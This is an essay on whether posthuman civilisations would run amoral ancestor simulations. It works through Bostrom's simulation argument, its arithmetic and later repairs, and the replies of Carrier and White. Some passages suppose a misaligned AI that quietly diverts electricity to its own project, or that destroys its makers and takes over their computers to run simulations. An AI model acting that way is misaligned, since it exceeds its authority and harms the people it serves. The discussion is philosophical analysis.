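# Would advanced civilisations run amoral simulations of their ancestors?

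## The simulation argument and where morality enters it

The simulation argument is a piece of philosophical reasoning about what advanced civilisations will do with their computers, and about what that implies for us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions must be true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level of development survives to become "posthuman", his term for a civilisation with most of the technology that physical law allows.
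2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of simulations of its own past, or of pasts like it.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The simulation argument concerns ancestor simulations, which are computer models of a civilisation's history detailed enough that the people in them are conscious. A famine in such a simulation would involve real hunger. A civilisation might refuse to run one for that reason, or it might run thousands without considering the hunger. Which is more likely bears mainly on the second of the argument's three propositions, but that proposition makes sense only alongside the assumptions and arithmetic behind all three.

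### Minds on computers, and how many of them

Bostrom's first assumption is substrate-independence, the view that a mind does not have to be made of brain tissue. On this view, a silicon computer running the right processes would have experiences too. He needs only a weak version, that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine detail, say synapse by synapse. The view does not have to be a necessary truth or imply that every program that behaves like a person is conscious. It also allows neurotransmitters and other small chemicals to matter a great deal to thought, provided they affect experience only through their effect on the brain's computations.

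Philosophers still dispute Bostrom's assumption. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) defends it against Peter Godfrey-Smith, who suspects that felt experience depends on specifically biological processes such as electrical oscillations in neurons. Chalmers replies that the parts of a computer also act on one another, so a simulation could reproduce the structure of those oscillations as well as describe it. He allows that the biological view remains a serious possibility. If that view is right, nobody inside a simulation can suffer, so the question of amoral simulations arises only if Bostrom's assumption holds.

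The second assumption is that advanced civilisations would have vast computing power. Bostrom works from designs that engineers already understand in principle, and cites Robert Bradbury's rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Simulating a brain would take far less. Hans Moravec estimated about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain by scaling up from a piece of the retina whose function researchers had already copied on a machine. An estimate based on the number of synapses and their firing rates gives 10^16 to 10^17.

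About 100 billion people have ever lived. Bostrom assumes 50 years for each of them and 30 million seconds per year, and estimates that simulating all human mental history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (His inputs multiply out to 15 times that, 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37.) He concludes that one planet-sized computer could run it all using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. The corrected figure might be 15 millionths, which makes no practical difference. The computer could still simulate more than 60,000 complete human histories every second, and a posthuman civilisation could build many such computers.

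These figures cover brains alone. The surroundings need only look right to the people in them. Simulators could leave out the interior of the Earth, store distant galaxies in compressed form and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody used a microscope. Simulated computers are harder to fake, because their users check results that depend on microscopic parts, and Bostrom accepts that a simulation might have to model them down to individual logic gates. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives much the same answer to a recent astrophysical calculation by F. Vazza, which found it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. He objects that the calculation assumes a fully comprehensive simulation, and that simulators could run vastly more of the simplified kind with any given amount of computing power.

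### The formula

Three quantities go into Bostrom's formula at the start:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to the posthuman stage.
- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

Suppose there are C human-level civilisations. Between them they contain C × H unsimulated people of our general kind. Of these civilisations, f_P × C become posthuman, each runs N simulations, and each simulation replays a history with H people in it. That makes f_P × C × N × H simulated people. C cancels, and the simulated fraction of all observers with human-type experiences is

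f_sim = f_P N H / (f_P N H + H)

H cancels too. Bostrom then breaks N into two factors. He writes f_I for the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N_I for the average number that an interested civilisation runs. Since N = f_I N_I,

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The fraction f_sim depends only on the product f_P f_I N_I. If the product is much greater than 1, nearly all observers like us live in simulations. For example, if one civilisation in a hundred survives, one survivor in a hundred is interested, and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations, the product is 100 and f_sim is 100/101, or 99 per cent. The computing estimates suggest that N_I could be far larger than a million. This gives the three propositions in symbols: either f_P is close to zero, or f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one.

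Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) themselves reported a flaw in the formula in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. H cancels only if the civilisations that run simulations had roughly as many people before their posthuman stage as the civilisations that never run any. For example, one civilisation might die out after a trillion people have lived in it, while another becomes posthuman after a billion and runs a hundred simulations of its past. The formula gives the simulated share of people as 98 per cent, but only 100 billion of the 1.1 trillion people are simulated, which is 9 per cent.

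Their first repair assumes that such differences are never astronomical, and their worked version sets the limit at a factor of a million. If simulating civilisations typically had 100 billion people in their earlier phase, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion to break the assumption. A civilisation with 20 billion people alive at any time would have to last about 100 million years, without dying out or reaching posthuman technology, to get to that number. Their second repair counts only people who live at our own point in history, close to the first fast computer processors, so extra population at other times makes no difference. A later paper, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, finds serious mistakes in both repairs. It corrects them and concludes that the resulting arguments are much less impressive than the originals appeared.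 The simple formula is good enough for asking what simulators would choose to do, as long as one remembers that it treats all civilisations as about the same size.

### From a fraction to a belief about ourselves

The fraction f_sim describes the universe at large. To draw a conclusion about us, Bostrom adds what he calls a bland indifference principle. Let x be the simulated share of everyone whose experiences are broadly like ours. Suppose we knew x, and knew nothing that made our own case more or less likely than anyone else's to be a simulated one. Then our credence, or degree of belief, that we live in a simulation should equal x:

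Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Bostrom compares this to a stretch of "junk" DNA with no visible effects. If 60 per cent of people carry it and you have never had a gene test, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it, however much you differ from other people in other ways. He also argues that if nearly everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, nearly everyone wins. In 2025 he uses the same reasoning against the reply that we may have been born early, before anybody has built a simulation. If all observers guessed that they came early, almost all would be wrong.

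Some philosophers reject the step from the fraction of observers who are simulated to our credence that we are simulated. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that it relies on our evidence about the limits of computers while setting aside our evidence that we have real hands. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that rationality ever dictates purely self-locating credences. We can grant the step here because what simulators would do does not depend on what we believe about ourselves.

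Even if we grant the step, the argument leaves open whether we are in a simulation. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are, and a person can accept the argument but deny the hypothesis by believing one of the first two propositions. Thomas (2021) points out in *Simulation Expectation* that Bostrom's argument, strictly speaking, only suggests a case for the hypothesis. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three propositions. In his 2025 FAQ he calls the argument "basically sound" and gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability", but declines to name a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions. He reports that people who hear the argument often tell him that one of the propositions is obviously the true one, but they pick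 different ones.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, puts his credence in the simulation hypothesis at about 0.1 to 1 per cent, and cites Chalmers's figure of at least about 25 per cent. Someone's credence could depend partly on what they think advanced civilisations choose to do, which is the subject of the second proposition.

### What the second proposition requires

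Bostrom counts a posthuman civilisation as interested if it contains even some individuals who want to run ancestor simulations and have the resources to run many. So f_I can be close to zero only if virtually every posthuman civilisation either lacks such individuals or reliably enforces laws that restrain them. He infers that advanced civilisations would have to converge strongly despite their different histories, and he looks for a force that could cause this convergence.

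Bostrom first considers ethics. Every advanced civilisation might come to see ancestor simulations as wrong because of the suffering they inflict on their inhabitants. He doubts that this is enough, for two reasons. First, it is not clear to us now that creating a human race is immoral, and we tend to regard the existence of our own as a great good. Second, moral agreement alone would not prevent the simulations, since a civilisation could condemn them almost unanimously and still contain one rich dissenter with a planet-sized computer. Civilisations would therefore also have to converge on a social order that can effectively ban what it considers immoral. Ethics makes the proposition true only if both convergences occur, and the chance of both can be no higher than the chance of the less likely one.

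The other possible reason not to run ancestor simulations is loss of interest. Posthumans might already understand so much that they would learn nothing from simulating their ancestors. They might also find recreation an inefficient way to get pleasure when they could stimulate the brain's reward centres directly. Bostrom points out that this would take a large change in motivation, since plenty of people alive today would run ancestor simulations if they could. Chalmers thinks a motive for running simulations could well persist. People already use them for science, engineering and prediction, and simulating many universes with different laws would help to map what kinds of universe are possible. He adds that ethics, expense or disinterest could defeat this motive.

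Even a thoroughly callous civilisation could make the second proposition true by losing interest in ancestor simulations. This would protect the potential inhabitants without anyone having considered them.

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* adds another reason for restraint, self-preservation, which does not depend on morality. A posthuman civilisation cannot be sure that it is not itself in a simulation. If it is, it depends on somebody else's computer. Any simulation it starts adds to the load on that computer, and the simulated people may start simulations of their own. Finite resources cannot support this forever, so eventually the computer fails or its owners shut down whatever threatens it. A cautious civilisation would therefore not run ancestor simulations.

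However, simulators could reduce this danger, as Bostrom describes, by preventing a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, or by ending the simulation soon after the civilisation starts to do so. Their own simulators, if they have any, might still not tolerate even one further layer of simulation. How much that risk deters them depends on how seriously they take the idea that they are simulated, and it is hard to see why virtually all posthuman civilisations would take it seriously enough.

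The second proposition could also be false even if every civilisation cared about simulated people. Such a civilisation might create a great many of them and give them good lives, and those simulations would count towards N_I just as miserable ones do. Amoral simulations therefore need their own symbols: f_A for the fraction of posthuman civilisations that run amoral ancestor simulations, and N_A for the average number that each of these runs. The fraction f_A cannot be larger than f_I, but it could be much smaller.

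### Amoral, cruel and constrained simulators

An amoral simulation has conscious inhabitants whose interests carry no weight in the decision to run it or in how it runs. Schwitzgebel imagines several possible creators of our world, and two of them show how amorality differs from cruelty. One is a scientist who regards us as laboratory animals and considers our suffering irrelevant as long as the experiment tests the right hypotheses. This scientist is amoral, and would presumably accept a painless version that gave the same data with the same resources. The other is a cruel artist who wants the Holocaust for its effect and refuses to remove Hitler because the work requires it.

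One would expect indifferent simulators to be more common than cruel ones, since cruelty requires a desire to cause suffering, while indifference requires only some other purpose and no reason to hold back. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* includes research, entertainment and economic activity among the uses of simulations that could end in catastrophe, and distinguishes inadvertent harm from intentional harm. A simulator who never realised that the inhabitants were conscious would also be amoral by the definition above, though perhaps less to blame.

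In a morally constrained simulation, concern for the inhabitants constrains both the decision to run it and what it contains. The limits might be modest, ruling out torture but allowing toothache. The labels describe how the simulator decides, not how much pain the simulation contains, so an amoral simulation of a quiet fishing village could easily contain less misery than a constrained simulation of the twentieth century.

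A civilisation with planet-sized computers will very probably have AI far more capable than its founders, and that AI may carry out, or decide, what the computers do. An aligned AI pursues the goals its makers intend, and a misaligned AI pursues other goals, but in either case the goals may be good or bad. An AI perfectly aligned with a historian who cares nothing for simulated people will run amoral simulations whenever the historian asks. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, distinguish the danger that unaligned AI poses to humanity from the danger of mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration. They argue that if we create such systems, avoiding both dangers would be extremely hard. People in an ancestor simulation would be digital minds too, so they could be mistreated even if their makers had successfully aligned their AI.

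Misalignment also complicates the first proposition. If an AI destroyed its makers and kept their computers, then on the natural reading of f_P their civilisation would count as having failed to survive. But the ability to run ancestor simulations would have passed to a capable successor, meaning whoever later holds a civilisation's advanced technology. If someone expects amoral simulations to be rare because powerful AI either destroys its makers or is aligned with them, they have to account for both that successor and the indifferent historian.

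## The argument that AI brings either extinction or restraint

One argument for expecting few amoral simulations starts from the AI that a civilisation would need in order to run them. It has five premises:

1. Running ancestor simulations in large numbers requires very advanced AI.
2. Such an AI is either misaligned or aligned.
3. A misaligned AI destroys its makers, and no ancestor simulations follow.
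4. An aligned AI carries out its makers' morality.
5. That morality forbids amoral ancestor simulations.

If all five hold, amoral ancestor simulations are very rare. This extinction-or-alignment argument combines ideas from different sources. Bostrom links extinction to dangerous technology and considers a moral ban on simulations, though he doubts that moral agreement would be enough. The historian Richard Carrier makes a much stronger moral claim in a rebuttal of the simulation argument on his blog, but he writes about species and their weapons and does not discuss AI alignment.

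### The premises one by one

Bostrom's 2003 paper assumes only computing power, but the simulator it describes also has to keep track of what every simulated person believes, in order to fill in microscopic detail in time. If a mistake slips through, the simulator edits the memories of whoever saw it, or goes back a few seconds and runs them again. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to do this kind of work and to find the ways of making a simulation look real that need the least computing power. That makes AI very useful to a simulator, though perhaps not necessary, since a civilisation with planet-sized computers might have enough power to use a clumsier method. But such a civilisation would probably have advanced AI anyway, so the first premise is a reasonable generalisation.

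No single meaning of "misaligned" makes both the second and the third premise obviously true. An AI might do almost everything its makers want but quietly divert a little electricity to a project of its own. If any departure from the makers' goals counts as misalignment, this AI is misaligned, yet it has not destroyed anybody. If only a lethal departure counts, misaligned AI destroys its makers by definition, but this AI is neither misaligned nor fully aligned, so the two categories do not cover every case.

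The third premise also joins two separate claims, that the makers die and that nobody simulates their past afterwards. In 2003 Bostrom thought that the most natural way for civilisations to fail was through some powerful and dangerous technology, and he gave molecular nanotechnology as an example. Tiny self-replicating machines that feed on soil and organic matter could kill everything on a planet, and since they would behave like bacteria, nobody would be left to run a simulation. But a misaligned AI able to defeat its makers could also operate their computers. The essay *Our Reality* proposes that our world is run by a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, which would be indifferent to the suffering in its simulations. The makers' deaths would not settle whether such an AI would have any reason to simulate people.

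The fourth premise is close to the definition of alignment, but an aligned AI pursues what its makers intend, and people often intend things they believe are wrong. Someone may object to factory farming and still buy factory-farmed chicken. The makers may also be a single company or government, in which case the AI would pursue that group's goals regardless of what the rest of the civilisation thought.

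The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise, that the makers' morality forbids amoral simulations. Some people who want AI to be safe already recommend running simulations on a large scale. The essay *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through the universe, it should spend a small share of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build human-level AI. The simulations are meant to give misaligned AIs elsewhere a reason to spare their makers. Simulators could carry out this plan with or without concern for the inhabitants, but either way it shows that someone can want AI to serve humanity without rejecting simulations.

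### What "extinct" and "aligned" have to mean

A shorter version of the argument would be that powerful AI either drives its makers extinct or is aligned with them, so hardly anybody runs amoral simulations. This doesn't follow if "extinct" and "aligned" have their ordinary meanings. An AI could kill its makers and then simulate their history, and an AI aligned with an indifferent historian would run amoral simulations on request.

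To exclude these cases, "extinct" has to mean that nobody able to simulate is left, and "aligned" has to mean aligned with a morality that forbids amoral simulations and actually governs what the AI does. The conclusion then follows, but it is no longer clear that every powerful AI leads to one outcome or the other. The AI that simulates its dead makers and the AI that serves the historian fit neither category. Ruling them out would require separate evidence about the goals of misaligned AIs and the beliefs of the people who make aligned ones.

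### Carrier's claim that only ethical species survive

Carrier accepts Bostrom's claim that at least one of the three propositions is true. He considers the second almost certainly true, that almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor simulations in significant numbers. He rejects the first because civilisations are hard to destroy. A little over a thousand years after Rome fell, Europe was surpassing everything it had achieved, and such collapses are brief interruptions over hundreds of thousands of years. He rejects the third because it requires a second universe, more complex than ours, to contain the computer and its owners, and we have no evidence of one.

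Carrier argues that any species ethical enough to have survived its own weapons would find it unthinkable to recreate its history, because that would mean knowingly recreating wars, plagues and genocides. An evil species that survived anyway would, he thinks, have no use for the result. Evil people do what benefits them, and a tyrant gains nothing from a world that he cannot live in and does not interfere with. Such a tyrant would rather spend the computing power on games and private paradises. Carrier concludes that ancestor simulations would be common only if there were "inexplicable goals plus extraordinary villainy".

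The first half of the argument depends on cruel species being less likely to survive. This is hard to reconcile with Carrier's view that civilisations almost always survive, because extinction could then remove few cruel species. Carrier could reply that present weapons are too weak to end a civilisation, and that cruel species will die out once they have weapons that can destroy a planet. In that case, the history of Rome is poor evidence that civilisations will survive such weapons, and he has less reason to dismiss the first proposition.

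It is also doubtful that avoiding self-destruction shows the right kind of ethics. Two rivals with terrible weapons may hold back because each fears retaliation, but simulated people cannot retaliate. Nuclear-armed states have avoided nuclear war with one another for decades, while their citizens have kept billions of animals in factory farms. A species can therefore be cautious towards equals without being kind to those in its power. The same problem arises if AI replaces weapons as the test. A civilisation that aligns its AI has shown that it can control a dangerous machine, but this is mainly a matter of technical skill, which a callous civilisation might also have.

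The second half of Carrier's case, that nobody evil would find ancestor simulations useful, works better against sadists and tyrants than against researchers. One of his readers suggested that governments would want to test political systems on simulated societies, since real societies take decades to show results. Carrier answered that the experiment would be monstrous, because the subjects would live through those decades even if the researchers waited only minutes. That is a good moral objection, but it would not stop someone who gave the subjects no moral weight. Carrier rules out selfish simulators because they would find the simulations useless, and he rules out useful experiments because they are immoral, so neither objection rules out an indifferent researcher with a useful experiment.

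Carrier argues that the simulations would have little scientific value, because nobody inside a universe can know its exact earlier state, so no simulation could reproduce real history, and because anyone who can simulate a universe already knows its laws. But researchers can learn from histories that never happened. Another reader compared this with weather models, which keep producing realistic weather long after their forecasts stop being accurate. Bostrom's definition of ancestor simulations includes variations on the past, so it does not require exact reproduction.

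Carrier and Bostrom also disagree about how much computing power a simulation would need. Carrier thinks that a convincing copy of our world would have to compute everything down to the smallest scale, and that one such simulation would need more processing capacity than a hundred billion galaxies could supply. A world with nothing finer than a tenth of a millimetre would need at least 10^30 times less, so he expects everyone to build that kind. Bostrom's estimate is so much lower because he assumes that a simulation fills in the surroundings only as needed. Carrier objects that people inside the simulation could detect these shortcuts. Earthquake waves, for instance, depend on the material they pass through, so detail invented later would conflict with what people had already recorded. If he is right, there will be few ancestor simulations, regardless of anyone's morals.

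The resources a simulation requires also matter to his claim that the simulation argument needs nearly all civilisations to behave in this way. When a reader asked whether one civilisation would be enough, he replied that one simulation among a million real worlds leaves the odds a million to one against our being simulated. That is correct for a single simulation, but if that civilisation ran a billion simulations, simulated worlds would outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. A single civilisation could easily run that many on Bostrom's estimates, but could not run even one on Carrier's.

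Carrier gives a clearer answer to Bostrom's doubt that creating a human race is immoral. Parents bring children into the only world available and try to protect them from its dangers, whereas simulators choose the world and could leave out the plagues and death camps. This makes the case against faithfully copying history stronger than the case against having children, but it does not count against simulating a much gentler past.

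AI comes up only briefly in the discussion under Carrier's post. One reader suggested that the simulators might be rogue machines with no sense of morality, and Carrier dismissed this as one of several improbable excuses with no evidence behind them. Another proposed that an unfriendly AI would simulate civilisations to work out why we see no aliens. Carrier replied that this was evil and inefficient. Only the inefficiency would deter an AI that does not care about evil, and the degree of inefficiency again depends on how many resources the simulations would need, which is disputed.

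### White's claim that survivors need simulations

Jeffrey White (2015), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, also starts from the danger that civilisations destroy themselves, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks a civilisation like ours will probably need large, psychologically realistic simulations of society to survive. Threats such as nuclear war are political, economic and ecological at once, and specialists who treat one part of the problem tend to make another part worse. Leaders could use simulations to try out policies, show people where each policy leads and win agreement without force. White therefore wants to change Bostrom's second proposition. The civilisations that become posthuman would mostly be the ones that had learned to run such simulations, and they would keep running them to stay safe.

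White cites research under way when he wrote as evidence that such simulations are feasible. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun had built CLARION, a computer model of how individuals think, and wanted to use such models to simulate whole societies. Jun Tani's group was building robots that predict what will happen next and adjust when they are wrong. Tani locates consciousness in that adjustment, and White agrees that to be conscious is, roughly, to feel the gap between the situation one expected and the one that occurred. If so, realistic simulated citizens who learn from their mistakes would be conscious, and simulating a war would involve real suffering. White nevertheless considers even a simulated nuclear war an acceptable means of securing peace, because a real one could end the species.

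Carrier and White both think that good character helps a civilisation survive. White follows Aristotle in holding that states do well under leaders who help their citizens flourish, and he expects societies run by deceivers to fail. But Carrier's good civilisations refuse to simulate history, while White's good leaders simulate possible futures to try to save their people. So even if survival selects for virtue, it is unclear whether virtuous survivors would run fewer simulations or more.

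White says that an efficient simulation contains only the complexity its purpose requires. Planners can learn a good deal about epidemics or bank runs from models with no conscious people in them, so he would need to show that some questions vital to survival require simulating conscious people. His appeal to Tani's theory of consciousness is a partial answer, but the theory is speculative. He also says that if we are simulated, we are living in somebody's possible future, not a copy of their past. Many such simulations would still resemble our own period, because their makers would be trying to get through a crisis like ours.

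The simulators White describes would not have to be amoral either. They might regret the suffering in a simulated war but judge that saving a real civilisation outweighed it. They would then have given the inhabitants' interests some weight. White asks what could excuse the bombing of Dresden if our world is a simulation, and answers that the simulation forces its inhabitants to face the hardest problems. But an indifferent government could run the same simulation for the same purpose without trying to justify the suffering.

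### How the two branches fit Bostrom's propositions

The extinction branch corresponds to Bostrom's first proposition, that f_P, the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, is close to zero. The restraint branch corresponds to the second, that f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations, is close to zero. Extinction makes amoral simulations rare only if it is almost universal. Otherwise, whether they are rare depends almost entirely on the survivors' restraint. Suppose that misaligned AI destroys nine civilisations in ten, leaving nobody able to run simulations, and that nothing else destroys any. Then f_P is 0.1, and if each survivor ran a million amoral simulations, there would be 100,000 of them for every real civilisation.

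The match with the second proposition is also imperfect. Civilisations that forbade only amoral simulations could still run a great many humane ones. The conclusion of the extinction-or-alignment argument would then be true, but Bostrom's second proposition would be false, and we might well be living in a humane simulation.

The essay *How I learned to stop worrying and love the shoggoth* instead takes the speed of recent AI progress as evidence against the first proposition, because it suggests that civilisations do reach the necessary technology. It rejects the second on the grounds that later AIs must simulate their past to predict the future better. But fast progress shows only that the technology is within reach, and the first proposition is also about whether civilisations survive it. In his FAQ, Bostrom says that we would have reason to doubt the first proposition if our civilisation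 came close to technological maturity with no clear peril in sight. If we found a hazard that practically no civilisation avoids, the first proposition would become more probable and the other two less so. Rapid progress towards an AI that nobody can control would look more like such a hazard.

### What would follow if we are not simulated

Someone might argue that because we are not in a simulation, either most civilisations die out or most align their AI. The first step of this inference is sound if one accepts the simulation argument. If we are very probably not simulated, then it is unlikely that nearly everyone like us is simulated, so either few civilisations become posthuman or few posthuman civilisations run ancestor simulations. In *The Simulation Argument*, a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, Bostrom says he believes we are probably not simulated. To be consistent, he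 has to give these two possibilities together a probability of more than one half.

A conclusion about AI requires several more premises. Most civilisations might fail to become posthuman for reasons unrelated to AI. Bostrom's first proposition covers nanotechnological disasters, civilisations that stay near our level until they die out, and collapses that leave primitive societies in place indefinitely. Those who expect misaligned AI to be the cause have to show that it is much more common than all of these. Similarly, posthuman civilisations might run few ancestor simulations because they find them boring, useless or dangerous to themselves. Crediting alignment requires showing that the usual reason is instead moral rules built into AI. These rules would have to prohibit humane ancestor simulations as well as amoral ones, because large numbers of either would make it likely that we are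 simulated.

We would also need a reason to believe that we are not simulated. Bostrom points out that simulators could fake the results of any physics experiment designed to expose them, so this premise is likely to be a judgement of plausibility. Someone who is unsure of the premise should be just as unsure of any conclusion that depends on it.

Even complete certainty would not tell us which branch is ours. Suppose someone considers only three possibilities and gives them these probabilities:

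- 20 per cent that almost all civilisations die before they can run simulations;
- 10 per cent that almost all survive but refrain;
- 70 per cent that simulations are abundant and contain 99.9 per cent of people like us.

This person then learns for certain that we are not simulated. That fact is almost guaranteed if civilisations die or refrain, but it had only a 0.1 per cent chance if simulations are abundant. Multiplying each initial probability by the corresponding chance gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0007. Rescaled to add up to one, these become about 66.5 per cent for death, 33.3 per cent for restraint and 0.2 per cent for abundant simulations. Death is still twice as likely as restraint, because the news made both more probable by the same factor. Any preference between them therefore has to come from other evidence, such as evidence about how hard it is to align AI.

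White infers from our being unsimulated that posthuman civilisations probably do not exist. He can do so because he has already argued that surviving civilisations need simulations, which makes it unlikely that one would survive and refrain from running them. Carrier thinks that civilisations are hard to destroy and that decent ones refuse to simulate history, so he attributes our supposedly unsimulated status to restraint. A third person could believe that half of all civilisations die out and the other half refrain. Learning that we are unsimulated would not show which of the three was right.

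### Outcomes outside the two branches

Five possible outcomes fit neither extinction that leaves nobody able to simulate nor alignment with a morality that forbids amoral simulations.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| An AI that outlives its makers | The makers die, and the AI keeps their computers and the ability to simulate. |
| AI aligned with indifferent people | The AI does what its makers want, and they give simulated people no weight. |
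| Several powers with different values | Rival states, companies or AIs each control enough computing power to run simulations. |
| Advanced computing without a dominant AI | People run simulations on vast computers, and no single AI controls what they do. |
| Permanent stagnation | The civilisation survives for a very long time but never becomes able to run ancestor simulations. |

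## How complete the restraint would have to be

In most of these outcomes, somebody is still able to run amoral simulations. Even if nearly all the civilisations able to run them hold back, such simulations may not be rare, because a single civilisation that doesn't can run millions.

### Counting simulations instead of civilisations

Bostrom's formula needs only a small change to count amoral simulations. Let R be the average number of amoral ancestor simulations per unsimulated civilisation:

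R = f_P f_A N_A

As before, f_P covers survival to the posthuman stage, f_A the choice to run amoral simulations, and N_A the average number that each simulating civilisation runs. If we set all other simulations aside and assume that every history contains the same number of people, the share of people who live in amoral simulations is R/(R + 1). (Simulations run by an AI that outlived its makers need a separate count, because f_P excludes their civilisation.)

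Suppose that one civilisation in ten survives to become posthuman, one posthuman civilisation in a thousand runs amoral simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then R = 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100, and the share of people like us who live in amoral simulations is 100/101, or about 99 per cent, even though 99.9 per cent of posthuman civilisations abstain.

The share falls below 1 per cent only if R is less than 1/99, which means f_A must be less than 1/(99 f_P N_A). The table gives approximate limits on f_A when one civilisation in ten survives.

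| Amoral simulations per simulating civilisation (N_A) | Limit on f_A for a share below 50% | Limit on f_A for a share below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

A lower survival rate relaxes these limits in proportion. If only one civilisation in a thousand survived and N_A were a million, the limit for a 1 per cent share would be about one in 100,000.

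An advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to reach the larger values of N_A, whether or not it wanted to. On the corrected version of Bostrom's estimates, one planet-sized computer could run a million human histories in about 15 seconds and a billion in a little over four hours. Bostrom and Kulczycki add that such a civilisation might last for many millions of years and colonise many millions of planets.

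The fewer posthuman civilisations there are, the fewer exceptions the limits allow. If there are only a thousand, a single exception makes f_A one in a thousand, so f_A can stay below one in ten million only if there are no exceptions. There would have to be about ten million posthuman civilisations before even one could run its million amoral simulations without pushing the share above 1 per cent.

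Humane simulations could also lower the share of civilisations that are amoral simulations, even if no amoral simulator ran fewer of them. If there were 10,000 humane simulations per unsimulated civilisation as well as the 100 amoral ones, the amoral share would drop from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, but just as many people would be living in amoral simulations.

### Civilisations of unequal size

The correction that Bostrom and Kulczycki made for civilisations of different sizes applies to R too. Let h be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before its posthuman stage, and let h_A be the same average for amoral simulators only. An amoral simulation replays a history with about h_A people in it. Provided that larger civilisations don't run systematically more or fewer simulations, the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is

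R × h_A / h

Suppose amoral simulators developed their technology quickly and had only a tenth of the average population by then. The ratio falls from 100 to 10, the share from 99 to 91 per cent, and the limit on f_A rises from one in ten million to one in a million. If their populations were larger than average, the limit would be stricter. Differences of this size hardly matter when the limits are so extreme.

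A millionfold difference would cut the ratio from 100 to 0.0001, and almost nobody would live in an amoral simulation. Bostrom and Kulczycki meant their first repair to withstand a difference that large, but *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* finds that their proof uses a different assumption from the one they state. As published, the proof requires each simulating civilisation to run at least 9,900 simulations. With the intended assumption, it requires about 990 billion. A planet-sized computer could still run that many in about 170 days, but the second proposition becomes much easier to believe, because it now means only that few civilisations run that many simulations, and plenty of enthusiastic simulators might stop well short of that.

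Their second repair avoids the problem by comparing people at the same point in history. In their example, we count only the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. Every history that gets far enough contains exactly one such person, however long it lasts. Any civilisation that runs ancestor simulations must have built such a processor, but some of the others may never have. Counting these people therefore gives a ratio of at least R, so the limits in the table are at least as strict for people at our stage.

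In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his book on virtual worlds, Chalmers notes that every ancestor simulation in Bostrom's formula replays a civilisation's whole past, though many would probably cover only part of it. He thinks this arguably changes the figures by only a couple of orders of magnitude. A hundredfold cut would reduce R from 100 to 1 and the share to 50 per cent, so it matters in the example above but not if N_A is a billion. Chalmers is more concerned that the formula omits some unsimulated people, whom simulated people would also have to outnumber. These might be robots with experiences like ours, or biological humans whom posthumans settle on other planets to re-enact history.

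### When every exception depends on one fact

We don't know the value of the fraction f_A, which describes what civilisations do. How this uncertainty affects our credence depends on whether civilisations choose independently.

If 10,000 posthuman civilisations each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of running amoral simulations, the chance that none does is about one in 22,000. But their choices might all depend on one fact. Perhaps anyone who understands consciousness well enough to simulate it also comes to care about it. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* proposes a different shared reason, the fear that somebody will shut down one's own world, and argues that if this reasoning is sound for any posthuman civilisation, it is sound for all of them. If the choices do depend on something shared, there may be no exceptions, however many civilisations there are.

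Suppose someone gives a credence of one half to perfect restraint everywhere, and one half to R = 100. Chalmers's version of the indifference principle makes our credence that we are simulated equal to the expected share of simulated people. Applied to amoral simulations, it gives

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100/101 = 0.495

or 49.5 per cent. It is tempting to average the two values of R instead, which gives R = 50 and a share of 98 per cent. But this treats a universe that has either no amoral simulations or a great many as if it certainly had a middling number.

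If N_A were a billion, R in the unrestrained case would be 100,000, but the credence would rise only to just under 50 per cent, because it can never exceed the probability that restraint fails. To keep the credence below 1 per cent, a person would need to be about 99 per cent sure of perfect restraint. That is a high level of confidence about civilisations nobody has observed, though it is easier to imagine having it than knowing that fewer than one civilisation in ten million makes an exception.

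The restraint has to be almost perfect. If the shared fact reduced f_A only from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, R would be 1 in the restrained case. The credence would then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.495, or about 75 per cent.

Chalmers finds that the same confusion leaves a gap in Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom's premises support high confidence that either something prevents large numbers of simulations or we are simulated. They don't show that, unless something prevents those simulations, we should be highly confident that we are simulated. Someone who gives even odds to universal restraint should be only about 50 per cent confident of being in a simulation, even if the universe is in fact full of them.

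### Whether numbers of observers count as evidence

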